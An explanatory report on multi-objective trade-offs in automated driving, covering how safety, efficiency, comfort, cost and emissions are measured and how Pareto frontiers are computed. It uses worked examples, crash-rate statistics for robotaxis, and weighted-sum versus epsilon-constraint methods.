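# Pareto frontiers for automated vehicles: trading safety, efficiency, comfort, cost and environmental impact

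## The competing objectives and what a Pareto frontier is

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. The simplest kind on sale has adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed and a gap to the car ahead while a person supervises, and the most advanced kind needs no driver. People want these vehicles to be safe, quick, comfortable, cheap and clean, but past a certain point, improving one of these objectives makes another worse. A Pareto frontier, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of available options that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. The options may be ways of driving, vehicle designs or whole fleets.

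### What the planner decides

Driving software commonly has three parts. In Apollo, an open-source driving system, a sensing component sends data about the objects around the car to a planning component. The planner computes a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point, and a control component turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. Planners differ in how often they revise their plans. FrenetiX, a research planner, computes a new trajectory at every control cycle even when the old one would still work, according to *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

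*Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses a simpler planner that picks one of up to ten actions every 0.75 seconds on a simulated freeway. It can speed up slightly, slow down slightly or hold its speed, and it can combine each of these with a left lane change, a right lane change or no lane change. The tenth action is braking, with a strength that depends on the speed and position of the car ahead. Even a small choice can affect several objectives at once. For example, a lane change may save a few seconds but make the driver behind brake and push the passenger sideways.

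Sunberg and Kochenderfer put safety and efficiency first among the objectives, and add passenger comfort, profit for manufacturers and operators, and environmental impact. They define safety as making unsafe situations as unlikely as possible, because engineers cannot guarantee that a collision will never happen when another driver can force one. Efficiency means reaching the destination using the fewest resources, especially time.

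The list can be much longer. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) adds obedience to the law, wear on the vehicle, and effects on cyclists, pedestrians and people in other cars. Choosing what to include is already a decision, because software that optimises a score does not account for anything the score omits.

### Where the objectives conflict, and where they do not

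The gap to the car ahead is a common example of conflicting objectives. Engineers usually express it as a time gap, which is the time until impact if the car in front stopped instantly and the car behind kept its speed. Human drivers mostly keep a gap of 1 to 2 seconds, and the international standard for adaptive cruise control, ISO 15622, allows 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, according to *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025).

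A longer gap between cars leaves more time to react and allows gentler braking, but it takes up more road. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), five-metre cars with one-second gaps each occupy 35 metres of lane, so about 3,100 can pass a given point in an hour. With two-second gaps, each car occupies 65 metres and the flow falls to about 1,660 cars an hour. Real traffic flows less evenly, but longer gaps still reduce the number of cars a lane can carry.

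El-Baklish (2024) notes in *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* that shorter time gaps between cars increase road capacity but raise concerns about safety and string stability. A line of cars is string stable if a small change of speed at the front fades as it travels back. If the change grows instead, the line is unstable, and in the worst case a stop-and-go wave forms.

In recorded traffic, automated cars trade following distance against traffic flow differently at different speeds. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) fitted the same standard car-following model to large sets of trajectories of human-driven and automated cars, then simulated mixtures of the two. The automated cars kept longer gaps at low speed, which reduced flow, and shorter gaps at medium and high speed, which increased it. They also tended to amplify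 slow fluctuations in speed, and where many of them drove in a row, flow dropped more sharply once the road became crowded. Lyu and colleagues treat the gap and the response to disturbances as separate mechanisms. If they are separate, a controller that responded more gently to disturbances could recover some stability without losing the capacity gained from shorter gaps.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer point out that driving much more timidly than people do can also make a car a hazard.

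The objectives improve together when a vehicle anticipates what other vehicles will do. Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*, simulated a car cutting in from the next lane. A reactive system, which responded to the car only after it had entered the lane, began braking 0.97 seconds before impact and crashed. A system that predicted the lane change began braking about 3.5 seconds before that point and did not crash.

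The ride was also smoother. Over the three seconds before the point of collision, peak deceleration fell from 6.4 to 4.4 metres per second squared. Root-mean-square jerk, a common measure of discomfort based on how quickly acceleration changes, fell from 4.67 to 1.93 metres per second cubed. A measure that weights vibration by human sensitivity improved much less, from 1.52 to 1.42 metres per second squared, and both values count as uncomfortable.

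When a neighbouring lane was free, the predictive system could change lanes instead of braking. This gave the gentlest ride of any strategy and kept the car's speed up, but it produced about ten times as much sideways acceleration as braking did. These figures come from one representative run of each strategy. Because the merge always happens in this scenario, the test also leaves out a likely drawback of prediction, which is that false alarms would make the car brake for merges that never happen.

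In the first case, the car has the same information and abilities whatever gap it keeps, so changing the gap only trades caution against traffic flow. In the second, the car gets information earlier than it otherwise would. Distinguishing these two kinds of change requires some definitions.

### Policies, dominance and the frontier

A policy, written π, is the programmed or trained rule by which a vehicle turns what it senses into driving actions. An objective assigns each policy a number to make as large or as small as possible. Usually, as Knox and colleagues describe, this number is the expected score over all the trips the policy would produce, with each trip scored separately. Researchers cannot observe this expectation directly, so they estimate it by averaging the scores of real or simulated trips.

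Let Π be the set of feasible policies, those that the vehicle could actually follow. Let $f_1, \dots, f_m$ be the objectives, each written so that lower is better; profit, which owners want to be high, goes in with a minus sign. Policy π dominates policy π′ if

$$f_i(\pi) \le f_i(\pi') \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad f_j(\pi) < f_j(\pi') \text{ for at least one } j.$$

In words, π is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible policies that no other feasible policy dominates:

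$$P = \{\pi \in \Pi : \text{no } \pi' \in \Pi \text{ dominates } \pi\}.$$

Some authors use "front" only for the objective values of these policies and call the policies themselves the Pareto set. This report uses "frontier" for both, because the context makes clear which is meant.

The comparison needs a separate number for each objective. *EvaDrive* (2025), which trains a driving policy by trial and error, keeps its rewards separate, arguing that a single score hides the trade-offs between safety and efficiency.

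Take five invented policies for the same journey, with two objectives, both to be as low as possible.

| Policy | Minutes per trip | Near-crashes per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 |
| B | 22 | 5 |
| C | 25 | 4 |
| D | 24 | 6 |
| E | 30 | 1 |

Policy B dominates D because it is two minutes quicker and has one fewer near-crash. Neither policy dominates in any other pair. For example, A is quicker than B but has more near-crashes, and C is slower than D but has fewer. The frontier is therefore A, B, C and E.

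With two objectives, you can find the frontier quickly by going through the policies from fastest to slowest and keeping each one only if its near-crash rate is lower than all the rates before it. The rates in that order are 8, 5, 6, 4 and 1, so you drop only D, whose rate is 6.

Anyone who wants shorter trips and fewer near-crashes has no reason to pick D over B, however much they value each goal. They might have good reason to pick any of the other four. That includes C, even though the most common way to combine several objectives into one number, a weighted sum, would not rank it first with any choice of weights.

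The numbers in this example are estimates. If each policy had driven only 1,000 km, five near-crashes against six would be almost no evidence of which was safer. If each had driven 100,000 km, 500 against 600 would be hard to attribute to chance.

Whether D is dominated also depends on the list of objectives. If D gave the smoothest ride of the five, adding comfort as a third objective would put it back on the frontier. Adding objectives tends to have this effect, and with enough of them almost no option dominates another.

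A Pareto frontier depends on which options are compared, and those options must be real alternatives to one another. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (Elayan and Kontar, 2026) applies the same definition of dominance to moments of recorded driving by automated cars in Washington, D.C. It scores each moment on safety, efficiency and the smoothness of the car's interaction with other traffic. Only 43 moments, or 0.23%, were on the frontier. This figure probably overstates how badly the cars drove, because a car boxed in at a busy junction cannot swap its situation for that of a car in easy traffic. Some of the moments below the frontier may have been the best that anyone could have managed in those conditions.

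### Moving along the frontier and moving it

Replacing D with B on such a chart corrects a mistake, and it needs no new technology or judgement about values. Elayan and Kontar call the distance between an observed point and the frontier "headroom". It is a fair measure of how much better a vehicle could do, provided the vehicle could really have reached the points on the frontier.

Replacing B with E is a move along the frontier that adds eight minutes per trip and avoids four near-crashes per 1,000 km. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the minutes and the near-crashes matter, and to whom.

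Now suppose that better prediction of other drivers makes a new policy F possible, with 21 minutes and 4 near-crashes. F dominates B, C and D, so the frontier becomes A, F and E. Engineers call this moving the frontier outward, although on a chart where lower is better for both objectives, it moves down and to the left. Someone who had chosen B can now get a quicker trip and fewer near-crashes by switching to F.

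Measured data show both kinds of movement. *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization* (2025) traces a curve by allowing an automated car progressively more time to cover a stretch of road, up to 30 seconds, and computing the energy it uses each time. Each point on the curve is a different balance between time and energy. The paper plots a curve for each of three control methods, and any distance between the curves comes from the method. It also tests limits on discomfort. These limits remove policies from the feasible set, so the best attainable curve either stays the same or gets worse.

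Ard, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic*, drove a real Mazda around a test track among virtual traffic and compared four ways of following the car ahead over five laps. Their model of a human driver burned 2.56 litres of fuel and followed at an average of 3.47 seconds. A standard reactive formula cut fuel use to 2.17 litres by following at 5.73 seconds. A controller that anticipated the motion of the car ahead burned 2.24 litres and followed at 3.32 seconds. On fuel use and following gap, the anticipating controller dominates the human model, but neither it nor the reactive formula dominates the other. Choosing between those two means deciding whether saving 0.07 litres of fuel is worth the road space taken up by a much longer gap.

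The researchers then added a communication link that gave the controller the planned motion of the car in front. Fuel use fell to 1.98 litres and the average gap to 2.75 seconds, both better than in the other three cases, so the frontier moved. Travel times differed by less than 2%.

Some of that gain came from the group rather than the single car, because in the connected run five virtual cars ahead of the Mazda were also planning and sharing their motion. On a harsher speed profile, the two anticipating controllers saved even more fuel compared with the human model, 26% and 32%, but their average gap was 8 to 9% longer.

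*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest field test of traffic-smoothing cars up to 2023, in which 100 cars on Interstate 24 in Tennessee used a controller trained to damp stop-and-go waves. Vehicles close behind the controlled cars used less fuel on average than vehicles further back, but they also drove more slowly, because the controlled cars slow down to open gaps that absorb the waves. The team could not observe the same traffic without its cars, so it remains unclear how much of the fuel saving came from smoother driving and how much from slower driving.

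Electric drive looks more like a shift of the frontier itself. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared electric and combustion cars running on adaptive cruise control in European road and track experiments. The electric cars kept shorter gaps, which would normally reduce safety, but they had over 85% fewer critical safety events, and emissions from the line of cars were up to 26.2% lower. Regenerative braking and the immediate response of an electric motor are plausible reasons.

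The comparison uses 269 pairs of cars in which the follower is electric and only 57 in which it has a combustion engine. It covers safety, traffic flow and emissions, but not the price of the car. For a buyer who cares about price, a more expensive electric car would add a point to the frontier without replacing the old ones.

The same distinction lets researchers compare planning methods without first agreeing on how much safety is worth. Sunberg and Kochenderfer run each planner at several settings of the weight on safety and compare the resulting curves. If one planner's curve is better at all or most settings, they can call it the better planner. In their freeway simulation, planners that inferred how aggressive the other drivers were could improve on both objectives at once.

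Such improvement, however large, does not settle which point to use. Sunberg and Kochenderfer doubt that safety can take absolute priority, because consumers will give up only so much efficiency, and a car known for arriving five minutes after its competitors would lose some riders. The people affected also want different things. Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and nearby residents among the interested parties. A passenger late for a train may want policy A, and a parent whose children walk along the route may want E, even if both read the table correctly.

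*Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) deals with driving situations where a car cannot obey all its rules at once. Its method first computes an approximate Pareto set of ways to resolve the conflict, and only then selects an action, using a preference that someone has to supply for that type of situation.

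## How safety, efficiency, comfort, cost and emissions are measured

The five invented policies in the last section had exact scores for minutes per trip and near-crashes per 1,000 km. Producing such scores requires deciding what counts as a near-crash and whether the minutes include waiting for the car to arrive. These decisions can change whether a policy is on the frontier. They matter most for safety, because the crashes people fear most are so rare that years of driving may not be enough to estimate how often a policy causes them.

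### Efficiency

The simplest measure is travel time, which Naidja, Font and colleagues (2025) use in *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving*. Delay compares the trip with an undisturbed one:

$$\text{delay} = T - \frac{L}{v_{\text{free}}}$$

Delay is $T - L/v_{\text{free}}$, where $T$ is the time taken, $L$ is the length of the route and $v_{\text{free}}$ is the speed a car could keep on an empty road. A 5 km trip that takes 9 minutes has a delay of 3 minutes if the free speed is 50 km/h and 4 minutes if it is 60 km/h, so two delays are comparable only if they are calculated with the same free speed. Simulation studies often use progress instead, the distance a car covers along its planned route in a fixed time.

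A passenger's delay is known by the end of the trip. A slow car also delays the drivers behind it, and measurements from that car alone leave this out. Average travel time also doesn't show how reliable a trip is. A trip that takes 20 minutes nine times out of ten and 50 minutes the tenth time averages 23 minutes, but someone with a train to catch has to allow 50.

### Comfort

Motion is easy to record, and Asua, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues (2022) used a smartphone to record it on a 26 km route near Bilbao in *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort in Car Passengers*. It is harder to know which features of the motion people dislike, and comfort still has no standard definition for automated vehicles, according to Aledhari, Rahouti and colleagues (2023) in *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles*.

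Most planners use acceleration and jerk. Rothenhäusler et al. (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, compute both from the motion the car actually makes, which can differ from the motion its software commands:

$$a^{\text{lon}}_{t+1} = \frac{v_{t+1}-v_t}{\Delta t}, \qquad a^{\text{lat}}_{t+1} = v_{t+1}\,\omega_{t+1}, \qquad j_{t+1} = \frac{a_{t+1}-a_t}{\Delta t}$$

The first formula gives forward acceleration from the change in speed v over a time step Δt. The second gives sideways acceleration from the speed and the rate ω at which the car turns. The third gives jerk in either direction. Dividing by a short time step twice makes jerk very sensitive to errors. If speed readings arrive every 0.1 seconds and one is wrong by 0.05 metres per second, the computed jerk reaches 10 metres per second cubed, although the passenger feels no jerk.

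Recommended acceleration limits vary. Asua and colleagues cite one study that caps acceleration at 1.47 metres per second squared and another that allows 2 because car passengers sit down, unlike many people on trains and buses. Rothenhäusler et al. use driver profiles ranging from public transport, the gentlest, through normal to aggressive. The normal and aggressive profiles allow harder braking than acceleration because people tolerate braking better. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) similarly limits braking to 4 metres per second squared and acceleration to 2.

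The best direct evidence on measuring comfort comes from *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 23 people in a moving simulator rated the discomfort of short pulses of motion, with peak accelerations from 0.4 to 2 metres per second squared and peak jerks from 0.5 to 15 metres per second cubed. The vibration model in ISO 2631, the international standard for how vibration affects people, predicted the ratings poorly. Two existing models that emphasise acceleration predicted them reasonably well.

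This is a reason to doubt comfort scores based on jerk alone, such as the one in Naidja and colleagues. A car holding a steady curve at 3 metres per second squared has almost no jerk, but it still presses its passengers sideways. The experiment only went up to 2 metres per second squared, so it provides little evidence about hard braking.

ISO 2631 remains the usual yardstick all the same. Its method filters the recorded acceleration to give more weight to the frequencies that bother people, then takes the root mean square over the trip:

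$$a_w = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T a_f(t)^2\,dt}$$

where $a_f$ is the filtered acceleration. A ride that scores below 0.315 metres per second squared, with all three directions combined, counts as "not uncomfortable", and one above 2 as "extremely uncomfortable". The grades between them overlap, so a ride at 0.9 is both "fairly uncomfortable" and "uncomfortable".

Motion sickness builds up over a trip, and its measure, the motion sickness dose value, leaves out the division by T:

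$$\text{MSDV} = \sqrt{\int_0^T a_f(t)^2\,dt}$$

The dose also uses a different filter, tuned to slower movements. For a given level of motion, it grows with the square root of the trip time. A policy that cut the filtered acceleration by 10% but made the trip 30% longer would therefore raise the dose by about 3%, since 0.9 × √1.3 is 1.03. The same policy would look better on the root mean square. The standard gives guidance on interpreting the dose only for vertical motion, but Asua and colleagues found that forward and sideways acceleration contributed much more to discomfort than vertical acceleration. Their study covered only three drivers, two cars and four passengers.

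Discomfort falls almost entirely on passengers, who feel a jolt within seconds and develop motion sickness over tens of minutes. Their comfort also depends on how risky the driving seems. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), 32 people rated their comfort continuously as a car drove in different styles, with and without a pedestrian, and the ratings changed with the risk they perceived. Some said their trust rose when a calmly driven car braked in good time for the pedestrian. Acceleration and jerk don't measure perceived risk, so a car that passed the same pedestrian half a metre away at constant speed would score perfectly on both.

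A smooth ride does not prove that a vehicle is safe. *Rigid Communication Topologies* (2024) measures comfort by summing squared accelerations and jerks across a line of cars, and treats smaller values as safer. An emergency stop would worsen that score even if it saved a cyclist.

### Cost, energy and emissions

A private buyer mostly sees the price of the vehicle. A taxi operator needs the cost per kilometre:

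$$c = \frac{\text{purchase price} - \text{resale value}}{\text{lifetime distance}} + \text{running cost per km}$$

Cost per kilometre depends heavily on the distance a vehicle covers in its lifetime. If better sensors cost $20,000 and have no resale value, they add 10 cents per km to a private car that covers 200,000 km, but 4 cents to a taxi that covers 500,000 km. If the taxi drives half of that distance empty, they add 8 cents for each kilometre with a passenger. The taxi's owner pays upfront, and riders pay later through fares over several years. Cost per kilometre reflects what the payer cares about well, but it leaves out losses that fall on others. Including those losses requires putting a price on crashes, which raises other problems.

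Engineers measure energy use in litres of fuel or kilowatt-hours of electricity per 100 km, and multiply it by the CO2 emitted per litre or kilowatt-hour to get grams of CO2 per km. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kg of CO2, so a car that uses 6 litres per 100 km emits about 140 grams per km. An electric car that uses 18 kilowatt-hours per 100 km causes 72 grams per km on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, but the same driving causes 9 grams per km on a grid that emits 50.

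The driving computer also uses energy in proportion to driving time. One that draws 1 kilowatt adds 2 kilowatt-hours per 100 km at an average of 50 km/h, and 5 at 20 km/h. This can offset some of the energy that a slow, gentle driving policy saves at the wheels.

Energy use partly duplicates cost as a measure, because the owner pays the energy bill. People near the road breathe in exhaust and tyre particles, and warming from CO2 affects everyone over decades. Emissions per kilometre track this harm only if the distance driven stays the same. A fleet that emits 20% less per kilometre but drives 50% further emits 20% more in total.

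### Crash rates, and how far a fleet must drive to show one

The direct measure of safety is the number of crashes per distance driven, with separate rates for crashes that cause property damage, injury, serious injury or death.

A crash rate per mile depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. According to the safety page of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving in 2022. That is 1.9 crashes, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers look about 75% worse.

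Rare events cause a deeper difficulty. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash. If its true rate is λ per mile and crashes happen independently, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the human rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the US average, the fleet needs about 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, without a death to bring the upper bound down to that rate. This would show only that the fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. With one death, the 3 becomes about 4.7 and the distance rises to roughly 435 million miles.

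Comparing two good policies takes much longer. Let their true rates be 0.9 and 1.0 crashes per million km, and let each drive d million km. A count of independent events has a variance equal to its mean, so the standard error of the difference between the two estimated rates is $\sqrt{(0.9+1.0)/d}$. The usual 5% two-sided test accepts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that test 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

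$$0.1 = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{1.9}{d}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{2.80^2 \times 1.9}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}490$$

To show which of two policies is 10% safer, each would have to drive about 1.5 billion km. Waymo's driverless record to June 2026 is 271.3 million miles (437 million km), and it pools many versions of the software, each of which is strictly a different policy. A developer will have replaced both versions long before they have driven far enough to compare, which is why safety is the least certain axis of any frontier.

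### What the robotaxi records show

Large differences take much less driving to detect, because the distance needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published a comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It started from 977 incidents that companies running highly automated vehicles had reported to the federal regulator between July 2021 and December 2024. The researchers excluded about a quarter, such as those on private property or with a person driving. After reading the written accounts of the remaining 736, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them to the police.

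Repair cost would be a poor measure of safety for automated vehicles because they carry expensive sensors on the outside, and a light bump can disable one. Such a bump may raise the measured cost considerably without affecting measured safety.

Waymo is the only company with a crash rate here because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. It had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. The figures for human drivers come from police records for the same urban areas and years, covering 222 billion miles. Both sets of figures exclude freeways. The table gives rates per million miles, either as reported by Teoh and colleagues or calculated by dividing their crash counts by their mileage.

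| Measure | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported contact | 7.4 | unknown |
| Crash that police would probably or possibly hear of | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Injury crash | 0.28 | 1.49 |
| Crash with a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Fatal crash | 0 | 0.022 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, and its injury rate was 81% lower. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The rows with few crashes are less certain. The cyclist figure is based on three Waymo crashes and is compatible with anything from about 60% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but this is based on two crashes. Having no fatal crashes is also weak evidence of a lower fatal crash rate, since human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and would have a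 one in three chance of having none.

Waymo's own figures cover five times the distance of the IIHS study. Through June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. It reports about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, against an expected 58. The longer record also shows a difference for cyclists, which the IIHS study could not establish, with 9 injury crashes against an expected 65. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference.

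The two human benchmarks for injury crashes differ by a factor of 2.5. Waymo scales its benchmark up to account for injuries not reported to the police and weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use unadjusted police records for whole urban areas. The overall reductions in injury crashes are still almost the same, though in San Francisco they are 90% and 76%. The agreement is reassuring, but the analyses are not independent because both rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

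These records compare robotaxis with the average driver, including drunk and distracted ones, so they don't show how robotaxis compare with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, which would exclude a collision between two other cars behind a Waymo that stopped abruptly. About half of the crashed Waymos in the IIHS study had nobody inside, which lowers injury rates regardless of how well the cars drive. Other companies release no usable mileage data, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that their crash rates can't be calculated.

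Crash rates miss some of the harms and benefits of automated vehicles. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, describe in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* a Waymo that held up an ambulance during the response to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer moved it. In its first nine months in the city, Waymo called 911 nearly 100 times for passengers who had passed out or could not get out, and a human driver might have dealt with some of these cases on the spot. Yarin and Anand also note that many riders, especially women, feel safer without a stranger at the wheel.

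### Surrogate safety measures

Researchers who want to compare two versions of a policy this month cannot wait for crashes, so they count more frequent events. The best known of these surrogate safety measures is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their present speed and path. For a car following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{follower}} - v_{\text{leader}}}$$

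A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind one travelling at 15, has a time to collision of 6 seconds. The measure is defined only while the gap is closing, so it doesn't apply to two cars travelling 5 metres apart at 30 metres per second, although the time gap between them is only a sixth of a second.

Post-encroachment time applies to crossing paths and is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and the next one arriving there. If a cyclist clears a crossing 0.8 seconds before a car reaches the same spot, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. The value is the same whether the car is travelling at 15 km/h or 60 km/h, although it has sixteen times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed.

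Counting events with either measure requires a threshold, such as 1.5 or 2 seconds. The counts can stand in for crashes only if near-crashes turn into crashes at a steady rate. Automation may change that rate, because if a computer reacts faster than a person, it can leave less time and still be safe.

A formula that converted near-crashes into expected injuries using the mix of crash types among human drivers would get the balance wrong for Waymo. Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes in Waymo's human benchmark but almost half of its own, because it has cut crashes at junctions by 96% and front-to-rear crashes by only 48%. In the IIHS study, most of Waymo's two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes happened when another car hit the Waymo vehicle from behind. Time to collision with the car in front does not capture those crashes.

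### When the measure decides who dominates

Comparing different rows of the IIHS table can unfairly make human drivers look safer than Waymo. Waymo's 7.4 contacts per million miles exceeds the 4.06 police-reported crashes for human drivers, but it includes scrapes that no one would report. More than half of human crashes never reach the police, which would put the true human rate above 8 even before counting scrapes. When comparing two automated policies, however, both measures can be valid but rank the policies differently. A policy that creeps through tight junctions may have more scrapes but fewer injuries than one that keeps its distance and drives faster.

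The choice of denominator can also change the comparison. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, as about half of its crashed vehicles were, its crash rate per mile with a passenger aboard would be twice its rate per vehicle mile. The overall rate would then be 2.56 per million miles, still well below the human rate of 4.06. In San Francisco, the rate would rise from 1.56 to 3.12, above the human rate of 2.40. The true comparison is unknown because neither the Waymo data nor the human data separate empty miles, and human taxi drivers also cruise without passengers.

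The same thing can happen to the invented policies. B is ahead of D because it has 5 near-crashes per 1,000 km and D has 6. Suppose a near-crash was counted whenever the time to collision fell below 2 seconds. With a threshold of 1 second, B might have 2 and D only 1, because D's near-crashes were milder. D would then be back on the frontier.

Frontiers built from simulation and traffic data mostly use surrogates like these, so it helps to compute the surrogates at more than one threshold. If D falls off the frontier at every sensible threshold, it can be ruled out. If D stays on the frontier at some thresholds, choosing between B and D requires deciding how much worse a one-second near-crash is than a two-second one.

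## How a frontier is computed, and what weighted sums miss

You can find the frontier among five policies by comparing them in pairs. A real planner has too many policies for that, because each setting of its following gap, braking limit or lane-change rule defines another, and scoring one may take a long simulation or weeks of driving. Engineers therefore have to search for good settings, and most begin by combining the objectives into one number.

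### The weighted sum

A weighted sum multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results:

$$S(\pi) = w_1 f_1(\pi) + w_2 f_2(\pi) + \dots + w_m f_m(\pi)$$

The planner looks for the policy with the lowest S. According to *Optimization-based lane-changing trajectory planning in mixed traffic* (2026), trajectory planners typically minimise a positively weighted sum of safety, comfort and efficiency terms. The method is popular partly because any single-objective optimisation algorithm can then do the search. If every weight is positive, the policy with the lowest S is also certain to be on the frontier, because any policy that dominated it would have at least one lower term and no higher one, and therefore a lower S.

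Only the ratio between the weights matters, so the score for the invented policies can be minutes per trip plus w times near-crashes per 1,000 km. Here w is the number of extra minutes per trip that offsets one fewer near-crash per 1,000 km in the score.

| Policy | Minutes | Near-crashes | Score at w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | **24** | 28 | 36 | 44 |
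| B | 22 | 5 | 24.5 | **27** | **32** | 37 |
| C | 25 | 4 | 27 | 29 | 33 | 37 |
| D | 24 | 6 | 27 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
| E | 30 | 1 | 30.5 | 31 | **32** | **33** |

A beats B when 20 + 8w < 22 + 5w, which means w < 2/3. B beats E when 22 + 5w < 30 + w, which means w < 2. So A wins below 2/3, B wins from there up to 2, and E wins above 2. For C to win, it would have to beat both B and E at the same weight:

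$$25 + 4w < 22 + 5w \;\Rightarrow\; w > 3, \qquad 25 + 4w < 30 + w \;\Rightarrow\; w < \tfrac{5}{3}$$

No number is both above 3 and below 5/3, so C never has the best score. It comes closest at w = 2, where it scores 33 against 32 for B and E. D never has the best score either, which is correct because B dominates it.

The weight also gives engineers poor control over the choice. Raising w from 0.7 to 1.9 nearly triples the value placed on safety but doesn't change the choice. Raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 barely increases that value, but it moves the choice from B to E, which makes every trip 8 minutes longer and removes 4 near-crashes per 1,000 km.

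Both effects can be seen on a chart with minutes on the horizontal axis and near-crashes on the vertical axis. Options with equal scores lie on a straight line, and w sets its slope. Lowering the score slides the line towards the bottom left, and the policy with the lowest score is the last one the line touches. The straight line from B to E passes through 3.5 near-crashes at 25 minutes. C has 4, so it sits just above that line, in a dent in the frontier. Whatever its slope, the sliding line passes C before it has passed both B and E, so no value of w selects C.

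A rubber band stretched around all the options on the chart would enclose their convex hull. Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, show that, in general, a weighted sum can reach exactly the undominated options on the edge of that hull. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard terms "supported" for options like B, which some weighting ranks first, and "unsupported" for options like C.

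Weighted sums can find the whole frontier if the attainable scores, together with everything worse than them, form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it (*Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume*, 2026). Driving often doesn't meet this condition, because a car has to pass an obstacle on one side or the other and can't average the two paths. When the whole frontier curves toward worse scores between its ends, a weighted sum finds only the ends. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns against using weighted sums when the frontier's shape is unknown.

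*Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) measures how much of the frontier weighted sums miss. In its driving test, an automated car shared a three-lane road with a human-driven one, and the planner balanced heading, lane position, speed and distance to the other car. With 200 random sets of weights, the weighted sum found 22 distinct undominated trajectories, while weighted maximization, which can reach the parts of the frontier a weighted sum misses, found 29. The largest gap in coverage of the frontier was 0.52 for the weighted sum and 0.28 for weighted maximization, on normalised scales. In a simpler problem, steering between or around two obstacles, the counts were 9 and 17. The weighted sum missed a modest part of the frontier in the driving test, but you can't tell from its results alone how much it would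 miss in a new problem.

### Two scores that can choose C

One way to reach C is to optimise a single objective and put a limit on each of the others. Mathematicians call this the epsilon-constraint method, after the Greek letter that usually stands for the limit:

$$\text{minimise } f_1(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_2(\pi) \le \varepsilon_2, \;\dots,\; f_m(\pi) \le \varepsilon_m$$

Suppose we want the quickest policy with at most 4 near-crashes per 1,000 km. Only C and E qualify, and C is quicker. Varying the limit traces the whole frontier. A limit of 8 gives A, 5 gives B, 4 gives C and 1 gives E, while no policy meets a limit of 0.5. Unlike the weight w, the limit has a plain meaning, and it works like a safety floor, whatever the ethical and legal case for having one.

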